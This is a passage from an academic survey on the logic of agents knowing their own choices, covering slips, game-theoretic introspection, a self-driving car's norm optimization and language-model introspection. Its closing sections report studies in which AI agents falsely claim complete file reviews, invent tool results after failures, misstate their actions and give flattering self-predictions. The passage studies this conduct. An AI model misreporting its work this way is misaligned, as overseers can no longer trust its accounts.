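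A random slip is different, because if nothing settles beforehand whether α's finger will slip, the histories with and without the slip belong to the same choice cell. α's option then doesn't guarantee that it bets heads, so [α]*bet-heads* is false even when the finger lands where it should. Under Horty's objective ought, α isn't obliged to bet heads either, because every cell in which it might do so also contains a history where it slips. More generally, an agent that can always slip can be obliged at most to try.

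A person can also move without choosing to. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who use a chip in your brain to send you for a walk. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, not just move your legs. If they controlled only your body, you wouldn't have chosen any option, so choice awareness wouldn't apply.

### Weaker axioms

The doubts affect different versions of the axiom. Let tries(a) mean that α is trying to take a, and let ⟨notice⟩φ mean that φ is true once α pays attention to what it is doing.

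| Axiom | Borderline pressure | Slip | Absent-minded act |
|---|---|---|---|
| does(a) → K_α does(a) | fails | fails | fails |
| does(a) → B_α does(a) | can hold | fails | fails |
| tries(a) → K_α tries(a) | holds if trying has no borderline cases | holds | may fail |
| does(a) → ⟨notice⟩K_α does(a) | doubtful | can hold | holds |

A cook who salts the soup while thinking about something else is acting absent-mindedly, but she would know what she was doing if she paid attention.

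Replacing knowledge with belief preserves the results from game theory. α's beliefs about its own option are still infallible, given consistency and exclusive options, and α still has full introspection about them. But the subjective ought ranks options by what α can't tell apart, so if α knows too little, correct beliefs won't restore its obligations. The nurse who believes but doesn't know that she is injecting poison also isn't informationally responsible for the patient's death. Holding her responsible would require defining informational responsibility in terms of belief.

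### Knowing only what one is trying to do

Davidson said that his copier knows only that he is trying. An axiom limited to attempts is the best response to slips, but it changes what α can be obliged to do. In puzzle 2, suppose that the buttons for heads and for refraining are adjacent, that α hits the wrong one of the two 5 per cent of the time, and that α thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

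| α tries to | Payoffs if the coin is heads up | Payoffs if the coin is tails up | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10, or 10 after a slip | 0, or 10 after a slip | 5.25 |
| Refrain | 10, or 10 after a slip | 10, or 0 after a slip | 9.75 |
| Bet tails | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The payoffs for each attempt are the same as in the earlier example where α couldn't tell these two buttons apart. Again no option beats another, so α has no subjective obligation to refrain, or even to try to refrain. Under the subjective ought, a small chance of slipping therefore has the same effect as complete confusion about the two buttons, even though α now knows exactly what it is trying to do. Treating the slip as another agent's choice and comparing the cases separately doesn't help, because if α slips when the coin is tails up, trying to bet heads is better than trying to refrain.

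The doxastic ought handles slips better. Trying to refrain has by far the highest expected value, so α ought to try to refrain. But α still has no doxastic obligation to refrain, since it might slip. Norms about results would therefore need a weaker operator that requires making a result likely enough. Broersen's 2011 probabilistic stit logic is a step towards such an operator, since it defines an attempt as a choice that maximises the chance of success.

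### Introspection as something an agent does

Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada treat introspection as an action that an agent may or may not perform. Their agents start without any introspective abilities and can acquire them for all formulas, for a single formula, or one degree at a time. An act of full positive introspection adds links to the model until the agent's indistinguishability relation is transitive. They show that the resulting logic has a complete set of axioms, provided the language can also refer to everything the agent can reach in any number of steps.

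They warn that such an act can have side effects, as in the clerk's case. At pressure 10 he knows that he is pressing hard. Introspection is supposed to tell him more about what he knows, but it makes his relation transitive. The relation then links all ten pressures, so he no longer knows that he is pressing hard.

Their operations concern knowledge of one's own knowledge, but a similar one is easy to define for choices. When α notices what it is doing, the operation removes every link between indices where α takes different options. Because it only removes links, α never loses knowledge of the facts. Duijf and colleagues use the same operation to convert models with labels.

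For belief, removing links isn't always enough. If α bets heads while convinced that it is betting tails, every link from its actual index leads to an index where it bets tails. Removing them all would leave α believing everything, in violation of axiom D. An agent that is wrong about what it is doing has to revise its beliefs, which requires adding links.

This approach no longer guarantees that α knows its option at the time, so α's obligations may still disappear when it isn't paying attention. But it distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. If two syringes look identical, the nurse can't tell which one she is using however carefully she looks, so she has an excuse. If she simply wasn't looking, she could have known what she was doing, and we can call her negligent. To express this distinction, the operation needs a precondition specifying when noticing is possible. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada's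 act of full positive introspection has no precondition, so their agents can always perform it.

### Equilibrium with less introspection

Some standard results in game theory need more than choice awareness. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* contains an example with three equally likely states and these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
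|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Row plays down | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

The row player always knows the state. The column player doesn't:

| State | Row plays | Column plays | States Column considers possible | Column's expected payoff from left | From right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | left | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | down | left | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | up | left | 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

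In every state, both players know their own actions and choose rationally, so their rationality is common belief. Robert Aumann proved in 1987 that if such players also have full introspection and a common prior, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a player who knows only the overall distribution of play and their own action can't gain by switching to another action.

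Here the column player can gain by playing right instead of left. Across the three states, the row player plays up two thirds of the time, so left yields 1 on average and right yields 4/3. But left seems better to the column player in every state, because it always considers state 2 possible and so overestimates how often the row player plays down.

The example works only because negative introspection fails. In state 1, the column player isn't certain that the row player is playing down, but it doesn't realise that it lacks this certainty, because it can't rule out state 2, where it would be certain. It still knows its own choice in every state, so choice awareness can't replace introspection about what the other player is doing.

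The paper then shows how far introspection can be weakened. Its main condition, "local balancedness", is weaker than full introspection and allows players to have false beliefs. Under this condition, players with a common prior still can't commonly believe that they assign different probabilities to an event. The paper also gives conditions for correlated and Nash equilibrium that don't require full introspection.

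Players can also do without beliefs about their own rationality. Common belief in rationality implies that each player believes it will choose rationally. A player that has worked out which options are rational is then certain that it won't take the others, which conflicts with the weak thesis about deliberation. Following Frederic Schick, Rabinowicz suggests that for most purposes it is enough for each player to believe that everyone else is rational, that everyone else believes the same of the others, and so on. A player in a game with several rounds may have to predict its own later choices, but the thesis allows this because the player isn't deliberating about them yet.

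Rabinowicz was less sure what to do about the common prior, which seems to require players to assign probabilities to their own actions before they choose. Under the definition in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, the prior only has to fit the players' beliefs after they have chosen. It needn't represent what anyone believed earlier, so players can share a prior without having predicted their own choices.

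## How well the assumption fits artificial agents

Most doubts about choice awareness came from human cases, such as a numb hand or a wandering mind. The axiom seems ideally suited to a program that stores its decision in a variable and can read it back at any time, though the variable may not match what the machine actually does. Language models have no such variable.

### Beliefs that are correct by definition

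Engesser and Ciabattoni define a norm-compliance optimization problem, in which an agent α looks for the decision that violates its norms least. Such a problem lists:

- the facts that hold or fail whatever α decides, including facts about what α believes
- the decision atoms, which are sentences that α makes true or false directly
- the combinations of decision atoms that α can choose
- the norms, each with a weight

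The definition treats α's beliefs about its own decision separately. If α decides to move right, the definition adds r, B_α r and ¬B_α ¬r to the description of the situation, where r means "α moves right". If α decides against it, the definition adds ¬r, B_α ¬r and ¬B_α r. The belief version of choice awareness therefore holds in every model of the problem, without a separate axiom.

In their main example, α is an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right and let the vehicle pass. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if there is a cyclist on that side. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming and that both norms exist, but it can't tell whether there is a cyclist. A decision costs the total weight of the norms it violates:

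| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The subjective cost of an action is its worst-case cost across the situations compatible with the car's beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because these situations need not be equally likely. Under the worst-case measure, staying is subjectively optimal. Objectively, the car should move right if there is no cyclist and stay if there is one.

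Under Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's subjective ought, neither decision would beat the other, so the worst-case rule is more decisive. It is also very cautious, because the car blocks the emergency vehicle whenever it can't rule out a cyclist, however unlikely one is.

### When the two optima coincide

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjectively and objectively optimal decisions are the same if the problem meets three conditions:

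1. It is decision-sound: α has at least one possible decision, and every possible decision is consistent with the facts.
2. It is local: every norm's condition refers only to α's own beliefs. α also has a definite opinion about whether each norm exists and whether its content is true, except where these are up to α.
3. It is truthful: α has no false beliefs about the facts that its decision leaves unchanged.

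The car's problem is not local, because the presence of a cyclist is a fact about the road. Engesser and Ciabattoni make it local by rewriting the norms. The car must now move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. With a weight of 1 for each norm, moving right has a penalty of 1 and staying has a penalty of 0 from both perspectives, even on a clear road.

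The car behaves as it did before, so the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind it. Under the original norms, staying on a clear road was objectively a mistake. The two optima now agree because the norms have been changed to require less of the car.

### Where the proofs use beliefs about the decision

The subjective cost covers only situations in which α trusts itself, meaning that the situation is compatible with what α believes there. Engesser and Ciabattoni must first show that every decision consistent with the facts has such a situation:

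1. Let w be a situation that fits the facts and in which α makes decision d.
2. By axiom D, some situation v is compatible with α's beliefs at w.
3. By positive and negative introspection, α has the same beliefs at v as at w, so v is compatible with α's beliefs at v.
4. At w, α believes that it is making decision d, so it makes decision d at v.

Step 4 is choice awareness. Without it, α might be doing something else at v, so v would give no information about the cost of d.

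This result resembles the "no overlooking" half of choice-set preservation, since every decision that is really possible also looks possible to α. The other half, that every decision that looks possible really is, doesn't follow. Suppose a rule-maker can enact the rule "x is obligatory if p" and can also declare x obligatory. If p is true, it can't enact the rule without making x obligatory, but it may think it can if it doesn't know that p is true. Decision-soundness excludes such imagined decisions by assumption, and Engesser and Ciabattoni call it a strong but necessary promise.

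The proof that the two optima coincide compares α's view of each decision with the facts. It uses locality and truthfulness for the fixed facts, but the two descriptions of the decision itself agree by construction. The same assumption lets Engesser and Ciabattoni translate local problems into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimization problem with good solvers. Wherever a norm mentions α's belief that it is moving right, the translation substitutes the fact that it is moving right.

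### When the steering fails

The following variation is not in their paper. Suppose the car decides to stay, but a fault in the steering pulls it to the right while it still believes that it is staying. No decision in the original problem fits this case, because the definition always pairs r with the belief that r. We can still compute the costs:

| Norms | Cyclist | Cost the car calculates | Actual cost |
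|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | 1 | 2 |
| Original | absent | 1 | 0 |
| About the car's beliefs | present or absent | 0 | 1 |

When all the car's beliefs are true, its actual situation is one of those it considers possible, so the actual cost cannot exceed the worst-case cost. In the first row, the actual cost is higher than the worst-case cost.

In the last row, which matters more for the theorem, the rewritten problem is still local, and also truthful, because truthfulness covers only facts that don't depend on the decision. But the subjective and objective costs of staying now differ, so the theorem depends on a fourth condition, correct beliefs about the decision, which the definition supplies.

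The translation into MaxSAT also gives wrong results, for example with the norm "signal if you believe that you are moving right". The drifting car doesn't believe this, so it complies without signalling. But the translated norm applies whenever the car is moving right, so the car violates it.

One repair is to define the car's decision as a command to the steering system. The car's belief about its decision is then correct again, but the norms must also be about commands. A car could send all the right commands and still hit the cyclist, but the problem can't include the effects of commands, because every sentence must be either independent of the decision or directly up to α.

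Another repair is to give the car feedback. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) mentions machines that learn to predict their own structure and movements and can keep recalibrating these predictions using sensor data. A car with such a self-model would soon detect the fault, but until then its belief would be false.

Engesser and Ciabattoni defend introspection by assuming that artificial agents have full access to their beliefs and reason perfectly about them. The steering fault also shows the limits of this defence, because a car with full access to its beliefs can still be wrong about which way its wheels are pointing.

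The argument works well in the optimization problem if it is only meant to defend belief introspection. The car's beliefs there are given as a list that explicitly includes its having no belief either way about whether there is a cyclist, so it can simply look up what it doesn't believe. In the full logic, an agent would have to work out what follows from its belief base. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that deciding whether a formula of this logic is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, which would mean that no efficient algorithm for it is known. If so, perfect reasoning would be unrealistic for a large belief base, even for a machine.

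### Systems that must know their abilities

The car also needs to know what it can do. Tao and Zhang (2025), in *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, argue that autonomous systems should satisfy

A_α φ → K_α A_α φ,

where A_α φ means that α has the cognitive ability to bring about φ. They define this ability using a relation that leads from the actual situation to the situations α's cognition presents. α has the ability if one of its actions leads to φ in all of them. This axiom concerns the options open to α. Tao and Zhang also say that a self-driving system must be aware of the tasks it is performing, such as slowing down, but their language has no operator for the option taken.

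The axiom follows from a condition on the models. If α can't tell s from t, then every situation that α's cognition presents at t is also presented at s. So an action that leads to φ in every situation presented at s also leads to φ in every situation presented at t. If α has the ability to bring about φ at s, it therefore has that ability at every state it can't tell from s.

Tao and Zhang base their argument for the axiom on real crashes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The system detected her six seconds before the impact but classified her as an unknown object. It determined that it had to brake only 1.3 seconds before the impact. Its designers relied on the backup driver to step in but had not built the system to alert the driver.

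The axiom concerns abilities that a system has, but because knowledge obeys S5 here, the same argument as for choice-set preservation shows that α also knows which abilities it lacks. The axiom therefore covers this case, in which the car was unable to recognise the danger. A car satisfying the axiom would have known that it couldn't foresee what would happen, which is a good reason to warn the driver. Nothing in Tao and Zhang's account suggests that the Uber car had this knowledge, so their axiom makes sense as a requirement for future systems but would be a poor description of that car.

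The assumption still has a gap when treated as a requirement. Tao and Zhang let α's cognition present no situations at all, because sensors can fail, as when a doorbell camera doesn't recognise a delivery person in very cold weather. If there are no situations, every action trivially leads to φ in all of them, whatever φ is. A system whose sensors have failed would therefore have every ability and know that it had them, which is the opposite of what a warning system needs.

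### What a language model chooses

For a language model, we first have to decide what counts as an option. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a random draw usually selects one. If the token is the option, choice awareness fails at the moment of the draw, because the model's computation up to that point is the same whichever token is drawn. The token becomes available to the model one step later, as part of its input.

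Larger units make more sense for agents built from language models, which act by calling tools, for example to open a file or send an email. The surrounding software usually records each call in the context, the text the model works from. Situations with different recorded calls therefore have different contexts. If α can tell situations apart whenever their contexts differ, α knows which calls it has made.

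This is knowledge in the sense of the logic, where α knows whatever its information settles, whether or not it uses that information. Experimenters can observe only what a model says and does, so their results directly test a principle about reports, namely that if α takes option a, then α reports that it takes a. When a report is wrong, α may have a false belief about its action, or it may have a true belief and misreport it.

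### Owning up to a word it didn't choose

An experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is probably the closest to a direct test of choice awareness. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

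A model could get this right just by noticing that "bread" doesn't fit the sentence. To test whether more is involved, Lindsey repeated the experiment, but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass on as it processes text) while it was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then claimed more often that it had meant to say the word, and invented explanations of why. A pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and adding the "bread" pattern only after the forced reply had no similar effect. So the model's answer depends partly on its internal state before the reply.

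Under normal conditions, the model can tell that it didn't choose the word, which gives choice awareness some support. With the added pattern, it claims a choice it never made. If the claim expresses a belief, the model violates choice awareness, because a consistent agent with choice awareness is never wrong about which option it is taking. The question comes one turn after the reply, so the experiment also tests the model's memory.

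Lindsey's best-known experiment concerns internal states in general. He told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The ordinary Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

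*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the models merely detect something unusual. The study added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections. Even when the models could choose between "changed prompt", "changed activations" and "no change", they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues could test only openly available models because Claude's activations are not available outside Anthropic.

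A similar problem affects studies in which models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the raw input did at least as well as the models. On one task with three possible labels, Llama 3-70B scored 0.46 and a classifier scored 0.50, so the model's success doesn't show that it was introspecting.

The unusual-state explanation fits the "bread" experiment less well. If the model had only been detecting that something was odd, the injected pattern should have made it more suspicious of the forced reply, but it became less suspicious. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports the view that a model's reports depend on its internal states. The experimenters altered the model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and its reports changed accordingly.

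Singh and colleagues' second condition for introspection is that the model must represent its own representations. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold would fail this condition even if it were always right. Choice awareness doesn't require this, since it doesn't matter how α rules out the situations in which it takes another option. A reliable mechanism would therefore satisfy the axiom even if it were simple, but Lindsey's models are not reliable.

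### Agents' reports of what they did

Tool-using agents provide a more practical test, since their records show what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files and report how they had done it. All the files fitted into each model's context. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

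In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of the agents in those runs, 52.8 per cent explicitly claimed a complete review, 27.5 per cent didn't mention the gap, and 19.6 per cent admitted it. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed completeness about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had touched every file.

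Some agents delegated reading to subagents, so the main agent might have repeated a false claim without knowing it was false. That is less likely for Claude Opus 5, which apparently doesn't use subagents unless told to. It left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete and claimed a complete review in 36 of them.

An agent with choice awareness knows that it isn't opening a file when it does something else instead. It must also remember this to know it at the end of a long task, so a false final report could be a failure of memory. However, forgetting seems an unlikely explanation for agents that have read almost nothing, and the record of what they did is still in the context.

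Smyth and colleagues suspect that training leads models to claim they have finished work when they haven't. If graders reward convincing reports without checking the work behind them, a model learns to claim completion. It may also have practised only on tasks so easy that it always finished them, and so never learned the difference between claiming to finish and finishing. Neither explanation establishes what the model believes when it writes the report. The results come from only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding, so the percentages don't apply to agents' work in general.

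Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, give some reason to think that an agent can make a false report without holding a false belief. A simple classifier could detect the mismatch between record and report from the models' hidden states, and prompting high-risk agents to review their record cut false reports by 40.6 per cent on average.

Other false reports come from missing feedback, as in the car with faulty steering. An agent may make the tool call it intended and not know that the tool failed. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents then state a value the tool never returned, or invent a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response signals the failure. When it does, agents report the failure honestly. In these cases the agent is wrong about the result of its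 option, which is compatible with choice awareness.

### Imagined tools

Agents can also be wrong about what they are able to do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, separates these errors from errors about what agents have done. In 10.3 per cent of the reports, an agent misrepresented its actions. One claimed to have updated 15 files when it had updated 14. In 3.1 per cent, an agent misrepresented its tools or capabilities, such as whether it could send an email. These are shares of users' complaints, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software tasks, also distinguishes claiming an action that isn't in the record from believing that a tool can do something it can't.

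The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that select nonexistent tools and others that wrongly assume they can solve a task for which they have no suitable tool. In terms of choice-set preservation, these agents imagine options they don't have. Overlooked options are harder to study, because an agent that never thinks of a tool produces no failed call to examine.

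Calls to imagined tools are fairly easy to block, because the software that runs the agent has a list of available tools and can reject calls to any others. But the agent may still plan as if the imagined tool exists, and so still violate the axiom.

### Predicting what it would do

In several studies, models predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares such predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations and twelve model configurations. In one evaluation, models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no linear relationship.

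| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions instead | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
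| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking a model about itself. Models behaved alike on some evaluations, but that doesn't explain the result, because on evaluations of how well they followed policies while using tools, up to about 97 per cent of the reliably measured variation was specific to the model. Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering.

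Other evidence on self-prediction is mixed. According to Lindsey, Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than another model trained on the same task, but Song and colleagues later attributed such advantages to models being good at predicting similar models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two small models on claims about themselves and about each other. Training improved their predictions considerably, but each model was predicted as well by the other as by itself. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, although this ability doesn't simply carry over from one model or task to another.

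These results don't test choice awareness, which concerns what α knows about an option while taking it. They do matter for plans that depend on α's later choices, because an agent that can't predict whether it will give in to an objection can't safely promise not to.

### Reports about reasons

A third group of studies concerns why a model gave an answer. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text they write before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result and compares it with experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices.

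A model that picks answer C because of a hint may know that it picked C without knowing why. Reports about reasons therefore don't test choice awareness directly. The axiom closest to knowledge of reasons is Ramírez Abarca's principle that agents know their intentions, but it concerns what an agent is aiming at, whereas the hint is a cause of the model's answer.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss two further self-reports. In the first, a model describes how it wrote a piece of creative text, which they don't count as introspection. In the second, which they accept as a minimal case of introspection, a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. This second report concerns how the model's choices come about, and again doesn't show whether the model knows which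 choice it made.

### A requirement instead of a description

One response to these findings is to treat choice awareness as a design requirement. Tao and Zhang argue for their axiom this way, and Engesser and Ciabattoni's definition of the car's problem can serve as a specification for engineers to meet. The crashes and false reports then show that particular systems fail to meet the requirement, without refuting it.

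For the car, engineers can test the requirement by comparing the stored decision with the position of the wheels and setting a limit on how long the two may differ. For a tool-using agent, they can have the software compile the list of completed actions directly from the record instead of having the model generate it. The whole system then reports its options correctly even if the model alone would not.

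Training the model itself has had mixed results. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' untrained reports of learned behaviour unreliable but shows that training can improve them. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its behaviour also changes that behaviour, so the model partly describes its earlier behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced false claims in an earlier model by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

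*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests a criterion that could help here, namely whether a model's decision and its report about the decision share computational structure. A model that met it would have a better claim to choice awareness than one whose reports merely happen to be right, because a change in the decision would tend to change the report too.

Defenders of the descriptive reading can fairly reply that the axiom is true of many programs when the option is the command itself. A planner that stores its next command knows which command it is about to send, and no experiment on language models casts doubt on that. But the theorems about obligation and cost usually concern what the command is supposed to achieve, and for options of that kind the axiom has to be checked for each machine.

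Calling the axiom a requirement also doesn't justify assuming that systems already satisfy it. The drifting car calculates a cost of 1 but incurs a cost of 2 because its software is designed on the assumption that the car is doing what it decided. If nobody has checked this assumption, the calculation gives only the cost of the decision if the steering worked.
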